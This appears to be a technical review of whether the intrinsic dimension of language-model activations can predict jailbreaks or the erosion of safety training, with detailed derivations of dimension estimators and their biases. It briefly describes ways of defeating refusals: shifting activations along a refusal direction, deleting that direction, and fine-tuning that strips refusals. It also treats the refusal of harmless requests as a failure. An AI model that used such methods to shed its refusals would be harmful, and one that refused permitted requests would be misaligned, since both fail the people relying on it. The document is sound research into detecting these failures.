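# Does the local dimensionality of activations predict when safety fine-tuning stops working?

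## What would it mean for dimensionality to predict a safety failure?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then train it more briefly to act as an assistant that declines to help with things like weapons or fraud. This second stage can fail in several ways. People find wordings that get around the refusals, some models refuse harmless questions, and later training on unrelated material can remove the refusals. Developers would like warning of these failures before users encounter them. Signs of them might appear in the long lists of numbers that the model computes between question and answer. Each list can be treated as a point in space, and together the points form a shape with a dimension, just as a line has one dimension and a surface has two. Researchers have begun to ask whether that dimension, measured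 close up, is related to safety failures, and they have meant several different things by the question.

### Tokens, layers and activations

Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with an integer from a fixed list. The model turns each integer into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer uses a token's vector and those of the tokens before it to compute an adjustment, which it adds to the token's vector. The running total is called the residual stream, and the vectors in it are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

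*The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) studies four models, including Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers and represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers at every layer. A prompt (the text a user submits) of 1,000 tokens therefore produces 1,000 vectors per layer. Just as three numbers fix a point in a room, the 4,096 numbers in a vector fix a point in a space with 4,096 axes, where the same rules of distance apply. The 1,000 vectors at each layer form a cloud of 1,000 points.

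### Local dimension

Locating a speck on a curled sheet of paper in a room takes three numbers if one measures from the walls and floor. But an ant on the paper can move in only two independent directions, along the sheet and across it, and every other route combines the two. The sheet's local intrinsic dimension is therefore two, however tightly it is curled. A thread hanging beside it has dimension one, and the dust in the air has dimension three, so the local dimension depends on where in the room one measures it.

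Activations work the same way. A higher estimate means that the points near a given point vary along more independent directions (Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues, 2026, *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*). Many methods estimate the dimension from the distances between a point and its nearest neighbours.

A shape much like the curled sheet appears in a working model. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to keep count of the characters in the line so far. The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie on a twisting curve. Six directions account for 95% of the variance among these averages, but only the count changes along the curve. A spectral measure, which is the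 number of directions that carry most of the variance, therefore gives about six, while an accurate measure of local dimension gives one. Both results are correct because they describe different quantities. Work on AI safety uses "dimensionality" for both, and also for the number of entries in each activation vector, which the developer fixes before training.

The choice of points matters as much as the choice of measure. Viswanathan and colleagues use all the tokens of a single prompt as their cloud and get values of around ten. Other researchers pool the last token of each prompt across many prompts and get values of around forty. When Viswanathan and colleagues shuffled the tokens of a text, the dimension of the one-prompt cloud rose, whereas earlier work had found that shuffling lowers the dimension of the pooled cloud. Their explanation is that the one-prompt cloud reflects how closely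 the parts of a text are related in meaning, while the pooled cloud reflects the mixture of texts in the collection. A claim such as "jailbreaks lower the dimension" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the cloud.

### Refusals and how they fail

The first stage of training produces a base model, which continues a request for bomb-making instructions much as it continues any other text. In safety fine-tuning, developers change this by training the model on examples of good answers, including refusals, and then adjusting it further using people's judgements of which answers are better.

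A jailbreak is an input or intervention that makes a model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Some jailbreaks are stories or role-plays typed by a person, and others are found by automated search. An attacker who has a copy of the model can also alter its activations directly. Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) did this to Llama-2-7B-Chat in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*. Before the change, the model refused 97% of the harmful requests in their test and none of the harmless ones. They then shifted its activations along the refusal direction, which is the difference between the average activation on harmful requests and the average on harmless ones. Afterwards, the model refused 3% of the harmful requests and all of the harmless ones. Complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones both count as safety failures here, and a study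 that counts only harmful answers will miss the refusals of harmless requests.

Safety failure is usually measured by the attack success rate. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the percentage of harmful instructions that a model answers appropriately instead of rejecting, as judged by GPT-4. The rate depends on a good deal besides the model. Park and colleagues ran three attacks on seven models and changed only the system prompt, the instructions placed before the user's text. Their system prompts described a personality and had nothing to do with safety. No model complied under any of these prompts without an attack. When the models were attacked, one prompt raised the success rate against Llama-2-7B from 2% to 58%. For another model and attack, the rate fell from 54% to as low as 2%.

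Comparisons of attack success rates between studies are even less reliable. An attacker who tries each request many times and keeps the best result will report a higher rate than one who tries once. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) treats such choices as a separate problem from the judge's accuracy. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) adds that the "harmful" requests in a test are sometimes not harmful. In one evaluation it cites, political requests had the highest success rate of any category, over 80% on two OpenAI models. If answering those requests was not a failure, that rate is weak evidence about safety. These problems also affect any claim that dimension predicts attack success, because the claim can only be tested against the measured rates.

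### Three claims

The first claim is that the local dimension of a prompt's activations shows whether the prompt is an attack. A researcher would measure the dimension of the token cloud at each layer, before the model writes anything, and use these values to separate attacks from ordinary text. Viswanathan and colleagues did this with a linear classifier and sorted 90% to 94% of prompts correctly on three datasets.

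Ordinary features of text might explain the difference, which would count against the claim. Jailbreak prompts tend to be long, odd and theatrical, and local dimension responds to ordinary features of text. In all four models that Viswanathan and colleagues examined, it rises with surprisal, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text. It also varies with grammar. Domenichelli and colleagues used 46 simple descriptors of a text, such as sentence length and the share of pronouns, to predict the local dimension around its last token. The descriptors accounted for between 44% and 55% of the variation in the middle layers of three models. The claim about prompts would be in doubt if attacks had the same local dimension as harmless texts matched for length, style and surprisal.

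Even if the claim passes that test, it doesn't show that dimension predicts failure. The labels in these datasets give only the type of prompt, and a safety-trained model refuses many attacks. To predict failure, dimension would have to distinguish the attacks that work from those the same model refuses.

The second claim is that a whole model's dimension predicts how easily people can jailbreak it. To test this, a researcher computes one number per model from the same set of inputs and uses it to predict how the models will rank on attack success rate. It would count against the claim if dimension and success rate were unrelated, or if the relationship disappeared among models of similar size and training, since larger models usually also differ from smaller ones in their data and in how much effort their makers put into safety. In Park and colleagues' results, changing the system prompt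 moved the success rate by 56 percentage points. One number per model cannot account for this change, unless the researcher measures the dimension again under each system prompt and finds that it changes too.

The third claim, the closest to a forecast, is that a change in dimension during training is a sign that refusals are about to fail. To test this, a researcher would save copies of the model at intervals during fine-tuning, measure the dimension of the activations in each copy, and record how often each copy refuses harmful requests. If the claim is right, the dimension will change before the refusal rate drops.

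A precedent outside safety is *Less is More* (2025), which tracked the average local dimension of activations through several training runs. In one experiment, small models learned arithmetic modulo 197. All of them soon got the training examples almost perfectly right, but only some went on to solve examples they had never seen. The local dimension of the training data fell markedly only in those runs, so it distinguished runs that training accuracy could not. However, the fall coincided with the start of the improvement, and a safety warning would need to come before the change it predicts.

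The same work suggests how a drop in dimension could be a false warning. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on a set of dialogues lowered the local dimension of its activations on those dialogues, but left it almost unchanged on Wikipedia text and Reddit comments. A drop on the fine-tuning data may therefore be a normal result of successful fine-tuning. If the dimension drops as far in runs where the model keeps refusing harmful requests as in runs where it stops, the drop doesn't predict a safety failure. The dimension also wouldn't predict the failure if it changed only after the model had stopped refusing.

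Predicting a safety failure from dimensionality is hard partly because the failure can happen quickly. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that models can lose their safety training after only a handful of fine-tuning steps on harmless data, which leaves few chances to measure dimensionality. The paper also argues that this fine-tuning preserves the model's internal representation of safety but disrupts the later step that turns it into a refusal. If that is right, refusals could vanish while the dimension of the activations in earlier layers hardly changed. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a theoretical result that, under certain conditions, the damage to safety grows with the fourth power of training time. Halfway through the training time needed to reach a given level of damage, only a sixteenth of that damage would have occurred, which seems to make early warning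 both more valuable and more difficult.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. For example, dimension might perfectly separate attacks from ordinary prompts in two models, even though one model is much easier to jailbreak. It might then stay the same while fine-tuning removes refusals from both models.

### Too few dimensions, or too many

People who expect a connection disagree about its direction. One hypothesis is that safety fails when the model uses too few dimensions. One author proposed this in an informal pre-registration, a list of predictions posted online in February 2026 before any experiment was run. On this view, refusing well requires a model to represent at the same time what the user wants, what harm might follow, and how else the request might be read. Jailbreaks would make the model represent fewer of these things. A persona ties the model to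 one identity, and a gradually escalating conversation draws its attention to its own recent answers.

The proposed test was to jailbreak a model, give it a task unrelated to safety that widens what it has to represent, and then repeat the harmful request. These tasks included describing a topic from five very different cultural perspectives and explaining the intelligence of octopuses. Arithmetic problems and simple factual questions served as controls, because any interruption might restore refusals. The author gave about 40% credence to the main prediction, that the widening tasks would restore refusals significantly more than the controls, 25% to the controls working equally well, and 15% to neither kind of task working.

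No results appear to have followed. Even a success would have been indirect evidence, because the plan was to use the models through an online service that returns their text but not their activations. The models might start refusing again after a digression about octopuses for reasons unrelated to dimensionality.

The nearest completed experiment, by Park and colleagues, offers the hypothesis little support. A personality prompt gives the model a persona, which should narrow the model and make it easier to jailbreak. The results were mixed. The same "conscientious" persona raised one attack's success rate against Llama-2-7B by 56 points, raised another's by 4, and left a third's unchanged, while some personas made other models safer. Park and colleagues did not measure dimension, so the personas may still have narrowed the models in some subtler way. They did find that the position of the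 activations along a single refusal-related direction strongly predicts whether a jailbreak succeeds. A count of dimensions would have to improve on that prediction.

A narrower version of the "too few" idea concerns refusal alone. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that when refusal training examples are too similar, they change the activations almost entirely along one direction, and an attacker can remove refusal more effectively by deleting that direction. The paper uses a spectral measure of the change that training makes, which is different from local dimension because a model's refusals could depend on one direction while its activations still have a high local dimension everywhere.

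The opposite hypothesis is that failure comes from too many dimensions, because extra directions give an attacker more room. Teo and colleagues argue that longer vectors let a model represent an abstract concept such as safety as a clean straight direction, which an attacker can then find and push along. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, make a different argument about the set of all images that an image classifier confidently labels "cat". If that set is low-dimensional, like a sheet of paper in a room, most other images are far from it. If it is high-dimensional, like a block that nearly fills the room, every image is close to it, and a tiny change will make the classifier label a dog "cat". Across 18 networks, they found that those with lower-dimensional sets were harder to fool. They suggest extending the idea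 to language but did not test it there.

The two hypotheses predict opposite signs: attack success should rise as dimension falls if failure comes from too few dimensions, and as dimension rises if it comes from too many. Both could still be true, because one concerns the activations that a conversation produces, and the other concerns the length of the vectors or the set of inputs that a network treats alike. That makes it easy to fit some version of the theory to almost any result. Researchers who find an association and only then decide which direction they expected have tested neither hypothesis. To test one, they would have to specify the cloud, the measure and the sign before looking at the attack success rates.

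## How is local dimension estimated from activations?

Most estimates of local dimension are based on how fast the number of neighbours within a given distance of a point grows as that distance increases. A computer can easily count these neighbours even when each point has 4,096 coordinates, which is too many for anyone to see the shape of the cloud.

When points are spread evenly, the number within a radius $r$ of any one of them grows as $r^d$, where $d$ is the dimension. Doubling the radius therefore doubles the number of neighbours along a thread, quadruples it on a sheet of paper, and multiplies it by eight among dust in a room. The rule also works on a curled sheet if the radius is small enough that the patch it covers is nearly flat.

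If points are spread evenly in ten dimensions, doubling a ball's radius multiplies the number of points inside it by 1,024. Only about one in a thousand of the ball's points therefore lies within half its radius, and most lie near the edge. Nearly equal distances to neighbours are a sign of high dimension, and nearest-neighbour estimators estimate the dimension from how much these distances vary.

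The quantity they aim at is the pointwise dimension, which Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, define as follows. Let $P(x,r)$ be the probability that a randomly drawn point falls within distance $r$ of the point $x$. Then

$$d(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log P(x,r)}{\log r}$$

If $P(x,r) = c\,r^d$ for some constant $c$, then $\log P(x,r) = \log c + d \log r$. Dividing by $\log r$ gives $d + \log c / \log r$, which approaches $d$ as $r$ shrinks to zero. Researchers can't take this limit with a finite cloud of points, because any ball smaller than the distance to the nearest neighbour is empty. Instead, they use the smallest balls that contain neighbours and treat the density of points inside each ball as constant.

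### The maximum likelihood estimator

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* (Levina and Bickel, 2004) uses these balls to estimate the dimension $d$, choosing the value that makes the observed distances most probable. Let $T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_k$ be the distances from $x$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours, in increasing order. The ball of radius $T_k$ around $x$ just reaches the $k$-th neighbour and contains the other $k-1$. If the density is constant in this ball, each of those $k-1$ neighbours has probability $u^d$ of lying within a fraction $u$ of the radius. The derivative, $d\,u^{d-1}$, is the probability density of a neighbour's distance as a fraction of the radius.

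Writing $u_i = T_i/T_k$ for the observed fractions, the logarithm of their joint probability density is $(k-1)\log d + (d-1)\sum \log u_i$, plus a constant that doesn't depend on $d$. Setting its derivative with respect to $d$ to zero gives the maximum likelihood estimator, or MLE:

$$\hat d(x) = \frac{k-1}{\log(T_k/T_1) + \log(T_k/T_2) + \cdots + \log(T_k/T_{k-1})}$$

The estimator divides the largest distance by each of the others, averages the natural logarithms of these ratios, and divides one by that average.

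Suppose that a token's activation has five neighbours at distances 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.25 and 1.3. Dividing the largest distance by each of the others and taking logarithms gives 0.262, 0.167, 0.080 and 0.039. Their average is 0.137, and the estimate is the reciprocal, about 7.3. If the distances were 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3 instead, the estimate would be about 1.7. The furthest neighbour is at the same distance in both cases, but the second estimate is lower because the other neighbours are spread through the ball instead of concentrated near its edge.

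The formula uses only ratios, so multiplying every activation by the same number doesn't change the estimate. This is convenient because activations tend to get longer from layer to layer, as Schulte and Rügamer found in three language models.

An estimate from four ratios is very rough, so researchers usually average the estimates from many points. They can take the ordinary average, or they can average the inverses and invert the result. If half the points have an estimate of 5 and half have 20, the first method gives 12.5 and the second gives 8. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) shows that the second method follows from treating all the ratios as evidence about a single shared dimension. But if the dimension differs from point to point, either average will hide the difference, which could matter if only a few tokens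 in a prompt are unusual.

### TwoNN and GRIDE

The assumption of constant density is easiest to defend in a very small ball. The TwoNN estimator, which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, therefore uses only the two nearest neighbours of each point. Let $\mu$ be the distance to the second neighbour divided by the distance to the first. The ball that reaches the second neighbour has one neighbour inside it, and the ratio exceeds some number $t$ only if that neighbour is within a fraction $1/t$ of the radius. By the same reasoning as before, the probability of this is

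$$P(\mu > t) = t^{-d}$$

This is a Pareto distribution. Each point in the cloud gives one ratio. TwoNN uses only local distances, but it normally combines all the ratios into a single estimate of $d$ for the whole cloud.

The median ratio gives a quick estimate of the dimension. Half of the ratios exceed the median $t$, so $t^{-d} = 1/2$ and $d = \log 2 / \log t$. A median of 1.05 gives a dimension of about 14, while a median of 1.02 gives about 35. When the dimension is high, a small change in the relative distances changes the estimate a lot, which is one reason high estimates are hard to trust.

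In practice, researchers use all the ratios. Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, sets out the usual procedure:

1. Compute the distance between every pair of points.
2. For each point, divide the second-smallest distance by the smallest.
3. Sort the ratios, and for each one find the fraction $F$ of ratios that are no larger.
4. Plot $-\log(1-F)$ against $\log \mu$, and fit a straight line through the origin. Its slope is the estimated dimension.

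Facco and colleagues also suggested discarding the largest ratios, which often come from sparse regions where the density isn't constant. The plot is also a check on the assumptions, because a Pareto distribution produces a straight line. Viswanathan and colleagues plotted the tokens of one prompt at every layer of Llama 3 8B and found the expected straight lines.

The weakness of very small balls is that random noise can dominate them. Denti and colleagues give the example of a noisy spiral with a true dimension of 1, for which TwoNN returned 2.99. Their alternative, the generalised ratios intrinsic dimension estimator or GRIDE, compares more distant neighbours. It uses the ratio of the distance to neighbour number $n_2$ to the distance to a closer neighbour, number $n_1$. When the density is constant, this ratio has the probability density

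$$f(\mu) = \frac{d\,(\mu^d - 1)^{n_2 - n_1 - 1}}{B(n_2 - n_1,\, n_1)\; \mu^{(n_2-1)d + 1}}, \qquad \mu > 1$$

where $B$ is the beta function, which here only scales the density so that the total probability is one. No formula gives the best $d$ directly, so a computer searches for the value that makes the observed ratios most probable. With $n_1 = 1$ and $n_2 = 2$, the expression reduces to the Pareto density of TwoNN.

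Researchers usually set $n_2 = 2n_1$, comparing neighbour 2 with neighbour 4, or neighbour 32 with neighbour 64. They do this because, by the scaling rule, finding twice as many neighbours takes a ball of about twice the volume, and so a radius $2^{1/d}$ times as large. The median ratio is exactly this factor for every such pair, so a median of 1.05 means about 14 dimensions for both near and distant neighbours.

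The harder decision is how large a neighbourhood to use. A larger one makes the estimate less sensitive to noise but requires the density to stay constant over a wider region, a trade-off that *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) describes. The common solution is to compute the estimate at many sizes and look for a plateau, a range over which it barely changes. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) looked for the plateau by eye for every combination of model and text collection. They mostly chose an $n_1$ of around 32, and doubling or halving it made little difference.

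But the best size can change during training. For Pythia, a model with public copies saved during training, Cheng and colleagues chose an $n_1$ of 4 after 512 training steps on one collection, 32 after 4,000 steps and 64 after 64,000. If a researcher tracks dimension through safety fine-tuning with a fixed size, that size may no longer be on the plateau, but if they change it, part of any rise or fall in the estimate could come from the new size.

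### Two other local methods

The tight local intrinsic dimensionality estimator (TLE) also works by maximum likelihood, but it uses the distances among the neighbours as well as those from the central point. Twenty neighbours have 190 distances between them, so TLE gets more information from a small neighbourhood than the MLE does. Viswanathan and colleagues used TLE alongside GRIDE and got qualitatively similar results.

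Local principal component analysis, or local PCA, instead finds the directions in which a point's neighbours vary most and counts how many it takes to account for most of their variance, such as 95%. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) explains that this works because a smooth curved surface is almost flat close to any point. The estimate depends on the variance threshold. It also can't exceed the number of neighbours, since 20 neighbours can differ from the central point in at most 20 independent directions. A researcher who expects a dimension of 40 therefore needs considerably more than 20 neighbours.

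### Spectral measures

Applied to the whole cloud at once, PCA leads to spectral measures. It finds a set of perpendicular directions and the variance of the cloud along each. These variances are the eigenvalues of the cloud's covariance matrix, written $\lambda_1, \lambda_2$ and so on. A spectral measure summarises how evenly the variance is spread over the directions. One common choice is the participation ratio, which Salvatore and colleagues used in their work on image classifiers:

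$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

The participation ratio runs from 1, when all the variance lies along one direction, to the number of coordinates, when every direction has the same variance. Five equal eigenvalues give 5. Eigenvalues of 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1 give $14^2/104$, or about 1.9, because one direction has most of the variance.

The effective rank, which Olivier Roy and Martin Vetterli proposed in 2007, uses entropy instead. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares $p_j$ that add up to one, and the effective rank is

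$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\left(-\sum_j p_j \log p_j\right)$$

This also gives 5 for five equal eigenvalues, but small eigenvalues count for more than they do in the participation ratio. The difference can be large when one direction dominates many weak ones:

| Eigenvalues | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 10, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 100, and a hundred 1s | 4.0 | 20 |

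"Effective rank" can refer to different calculations. Roy and Vetterli's version uses singular values, which for a centred cloud are proportional to the square roots of these eigenvalues. For the eigenvalues 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1, it gives 4.3, whereas using the eigenvalues directly gives 2.7.

Spectral measures and local dimension can differ for any curved line, as they do for the character-counting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circle has a local dimension of 1, but its participation ratio is 2 because it extends equally in two perpendicular directions. The difference can be larger when a line winds through more dimensions. For example, the points with the twenty coordinates $\cos t, \sin t, \cos 2t, \sin 2t, \ldots, \cos 10t, \sin 10t$, with $t$ spaced evenly from 0 to $2\pi$, lie on a single loop with a local dimension of 1. The coordinates all have the same variance and are uncorrelated,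 so the participation ratio and the effective rank are both 20.

The participation ratio can also be lower than the local dimension. A long, thin cloud of points in five dimensions has a local dimension of 5 everywhere, but its participation ratio can be close to 1. For images of a single kind of object in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, Salvatore and colleagues found a participation ratio of about 10 and a TwoNN dimension of about 20. A spectral measure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on local dimension.

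Nearest-neighbour estimates and measures based on spread are related, though. Hadfield analysed TwoNN on a simple bell-shaped cloud with a different spread along each axis, and arrived at a new measure of dimension that depends only on those spreads. A direction much thinner than the typical gap between neighbours barely affects the distances between them, so stretching or flattening a cloud can shift a nearest-neighbour estimate even though the true local dimension stays the same. A change in both kinds of measure after fine-tuning therefore doesn't establish that the number of independent directions has changed.

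### Which points make up the cloud

Two studies illustrate the difference between one-prompt clouds and clouds of last tokens. Cheng and colleagues cut three collections of English text into 20-token sequences, ran them through five models and kept only the activation of each sequence's last token, the only one computed from the whole sequence. Each cloud had 10,000 points. Viswanathan and colleagues built a separate cloud from each of 2,244 prompts, with 1,024 points per cloud.

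| | Cheng and colleagues | Viswanathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Last tokens of many texts | All tokens of one text |
| Number of points | 10,000 | 1,024 |
| Estimator | GRIDE | GRIDE |
| Neighbours compared | Usually around 32 and 64 | 2 and 4 |
| Typical dimension | Around 40 | Around 10 |
| Effect of shuffling | Lowers it | Raises it |

Viswanathan and colleagues give the figure of 40 for last-token clouds in general. Cheng and colleagues say only that the dimension of their own clouds is on the order of ten, which they contrast with the 4,096 entries in each vector.

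More surprisingly, shuffling had opposite effects in the two studies. In Cheng and colleagues' ordinary text, the dimension peaks in the middle layers. When they shuffled the tokens of each collection before cutting it into sequences, the dimension stayed low in every layer. They infer that the peak comes from the model's processing of language, which shuffled text gives it little chance to do. The peak also grows during Pythia's training, which supports this view. In Viswanathan and colleagues' clouds from single prompts, the peak rose steadily as they broke the prompt into smaller blocks before shuffling.

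The choice of cloud seems to explain the conflict, because the results still differed when Viswanathan and colleagues built both kinds of cloud from the same prompts. For the last-token cloud, they took a 20-token passage from each of the 2,244 prompts and shuffled only within the passage. Shuffling again lowered the peak in the last-token cloud and raised it in the one-prompt cloud. Without this comparison, the two groups' different shuffling methods might have explained the conflict. Cheng and colleagues mixed tokens across a whole collection, while Viswanathan and colleagues mixed them within a prompt. Cheng and colleagues also used different neighbourhood sizes for ordinary and shuffled text in 12 of their 15 combinations of model and collection.

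It is less clear why shuffling raises the dimension of the one-prompt cloud but lowers that of the last-token cloud. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that tokens with related meanings occupy fewer dimensions and that shuffling weakens the relation, which explains the rise. But they also attribute the fall to shuffled passages having less meaning in common, and by the same reasoning that should raise the dimension. Cheng and colleagues' account seems more natural for last tokens. Coherent passages can differ in subject, tone, grammar and much else, and a model that extracts these differences will spread the passages' last tokens along many directions. Shuffled passages have fewer differences for the model to extract.

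A second experiment on one-prompt clouds supports the link between dimension and coherence. Viswanathan and colleagues replaced between 10% and 100% of the words in a text with random ones, leaving the rest in order. The average dimension rose as more words were replaced. The rise was visible at 10% and mostly levelled off between 40% and 60%.

The choice of cloud also changes how dimension relates to surprisal. For OPT-6.7B, Viswanathan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.69 between the TwoNN dimension of a prompt's tokens and the prompt's average surprisal. (A rank correlation of 1 means that the two always rise together, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) Earlier work on last-token clouds compared whole text collections. It found a correlation of only 0.13 with TwoNN, which could easily be due to chance, and 0.51 with another local estimator.

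Each kind of cloud has a drawback for safety research. A one-prompt cloud gives a dimension estimate for each incoming prompt, so it can be used to detect attacks, but the prompt must be long. Viswanathan and colleagues put the requirement at roughly 500 tokens, and most harmful requests are much shorter. A last-token cloud can include short requests, but its dimension partly reflects how varied the requests are. If a researcher compared 1,000 harmful requests, mostly about weapons and drugs, with 1,000 harmless ones on everything from cookery to tax law, the harmless cloud could well have the higher dimension even if the model had no safety training.

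A third option is to estimate the dimension around one prompt's last token, with the last tokens of other prompts as its neighbours. This gives a value for each prompt, however short. But the value depends on the other prompts in the collection, so adding a hundred near-copies of the prompt could change it completely.

### What a study has to report

A reported local dimension of 12 means little unless the study also gives several other details, including the layer. In four of the five models that Cheng and colleagues examined, the peak in dimension began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, while in OPT-6.7B it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. Comparing two models at layer 10 could therefore mean measuring one during its peak and the other before it. The final layer needs separate treatment because models apply an extra normalisation there that drastically alters the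 activations, so Schulte and Rügamer leave it out of most of their plots.

The token position matters whenever the cloud has one point per prompt. In a chat model, the last token before the answer is often a formatting marker that is the same for every prompt. Its activations may have a different dimension from those of the last word the user typed. If a study's description gives the position only as "last token", readers can't tell which of the two was used.

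Studies should report both the number of points and the neighbourhood size, because together they determine the scale of the measurement. By the scaling rule, ten times as many points bring the neighbours closer by a factor of $10^{1/d}$. This is about 1.26 in ten dimensions but only 1.06 in forty, so extra data does little to shrink neighbourhoods in a high-dimensional cloud. A 200-token prompt and a 1,000-token prompt are therefore measured at different scales even with identical estimator settings. Viswanathan and colleagues avoided this in their main analysis by cutting every prompt to 1,024 tokens.

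The remaining choice is which distance to use. Cheng et al. and Viswanathan et al. use Euclidean (straight-line) distance. An alternative is cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors. If the activations vary in length independently of direction, switching to cosine distance removes one dimension from the cloud. It can also change which points count as neighbours, and therefore every ratio in the formulas.

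## How do sample size, noise and curvature distort the estimates?

The formulas for local dimension are exact only when the points are independent, very close together, evenly spread and free of noise. Activations are unlikely to meet all these conditions, and the resulting errors can be larger than the differences safety researchers hope to detect. Some errors lower the estimate and others raise it, so a plausible value can result from two large errors that cancel.

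### Too few points

The typical distance from a point to its nearest neighbour shrinks as $N^{-1/d}$, where $N$ is the number of points and $d$ is the dimension. Halving that distance in forty dimensions would take $2^{40}$, or about a trillion, times as many points.

Even the nearest neighbours in a high-dimensional cloud are far away. If 5,000 points are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1, the point nearest the centre is typically about 0.01 away from it in two dimensions, 0.43 in ten and 0.81 in forty.

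Neighbourhoods this large usually stick out past the edge of the cloud. The part outside is empty, so the number of neighbours grows more slowly than $r^d$ and the estimate is too low. This affects nearly every point in a high-dimensional ball, because most points lie near its surface. *Manifold-adaptive dimension estimation revisited* (Benkő, Stippinger and colleagues, 2020) isolates the effect by simulating cubes whose opposite faces join up, leaving no edges. Nearest-neighbour estimates approached the true dimension much faster on these cubes than on ordinary ones.

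Schulte and Rügamer measured the bias of TwoNN and the MLE with 5,000 points on balls of known dimension, using 20 simulated datasets for each. Both underestimated the dimension, and the shortfall grew with the true dimension. The number of coordinates in the surrounding space hardly affected the estimate for a 50-dimensional ball, so the 4,096 entries in an activation vector are not a problem in themselves.

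Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux ran similar tests, averaging over 100 simulated samples. Their results for balls give an idea of the size of the error:

| True dimension | TwoNN, 500 points | TwoNN, 2,000 points | MLE, 2,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 8.4 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 14.6 |

Quadrupling the number of points reduced TwoNN's error in 20 dimensions by less than a sixth. In higher dimensions, some estimates barely rise as the true dimension increases. *Local intrinsic dimensionality estimators based on concentration of measure* (Bac and Zinovyev, 2020) found that the MLE levels off at a few tens of dimensions.

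Estimates for language models fall in the range where TwoNN compresses differences between high dimensions. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that TwoNN estimates peak between 19 and 22 in all six models it examines. Part of this close agreement could come from the compression.

Capelli (2026), in *Derivation of the Sample-Size Scaling of TWO-NN Intrinsic-Dimension Estimates*, worked out how quickly the bias should shrink. If the density varies smoothly, the probability of finding a point within distance $r$ is

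$$P(r) = c\,r^d\,(1 + c_2 r^2 + \cdots)$$

The bracket has no term in $r$, because away from an edge a rise in density on one side of the centre offsets a fall on the other. The dimension measured at radius $r$ is the slope of $\log P$ against $\log r$, which is about $d + 2c_2r^2$. Since $r$ shrinks as $N^{-1/d}$, the estimate approaches the truth as

$$\hat d(N) \approx d + C\,N^{-2/d}$$

The constant $C$ depends on the density and curvature, and is negative when the estimate is too low. Edges add an error term that shrinks more slowly, as $N^{-1/d}$.

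Capelli tested the effect of sample size on simulations of a small molecule with ten heavy atoms, whose possible shapes have exactly 24 dimensions. The TwoNN estimate was 7.6 with 100 shapes, 13.1 with 10,000 and 15.6 with 200,000. It was still rising because, in 24 dimensions, 2,000 times as much data only halves the leading term in the error.

### Random error at a single point

Bias is a separate problem from random scatter, which is large when researchers estimate the dimension around one token or one prompt. The scatter of the MLE follows from the probability distribution of the distances. When the density is constant, the logarithm of each ratio $T_k/T_i$ behaves like an independent draw from an exponential distribution with mean $1/d$. With $k$ neighbours there are $k-1$ ratios, and the sum $S$ of their logarithms has a gamma distribution with shape $k-1$ and rate $d$. The estimate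 is $(k-1)/S$, and the standard formulas for the inverse of a gamma variable give

$$\text{mean} = \frac{k-1}{k-2}\,d, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{k-1}{(k-2)\sqrt{k-3}}\,d$$

With 20 neighbours, the estimates have a mean of $1.06d$ and a standard deviation of $0.26d$, about a quarter of the true dimension $d$. If every token in a prompt had a true local dimension of 10, estimates of 8 and 13 would both be common. Halving the standard deviation requires nearly 70 neighbours, which enlarges the neighbourhood.

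Using more points reduces the scatter in the estimates. In Capelli's molecular data, a TwoNN estimate from $N$ points had a relative standard deviation of about $1.2/\sqrt{N}$. The same rule would give 4% for a prompt of 1,024 tokens and 8% for one of 200, if the tokens behaved like independent points. But adding points barely reduces the bias, so a large study can have a narrow error bar around a wrong value. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux's TwoNN estimates for a 20-dimensional sphere with 2,000 points averaged 16.7, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

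### Noise

Noise usually raises dimensionality estimates, especially in neighbourhoods as small as TwoNN's. A slightly fuzzy thread looks like a line from across the room, but under a microscope the fuzz extends in every direction.

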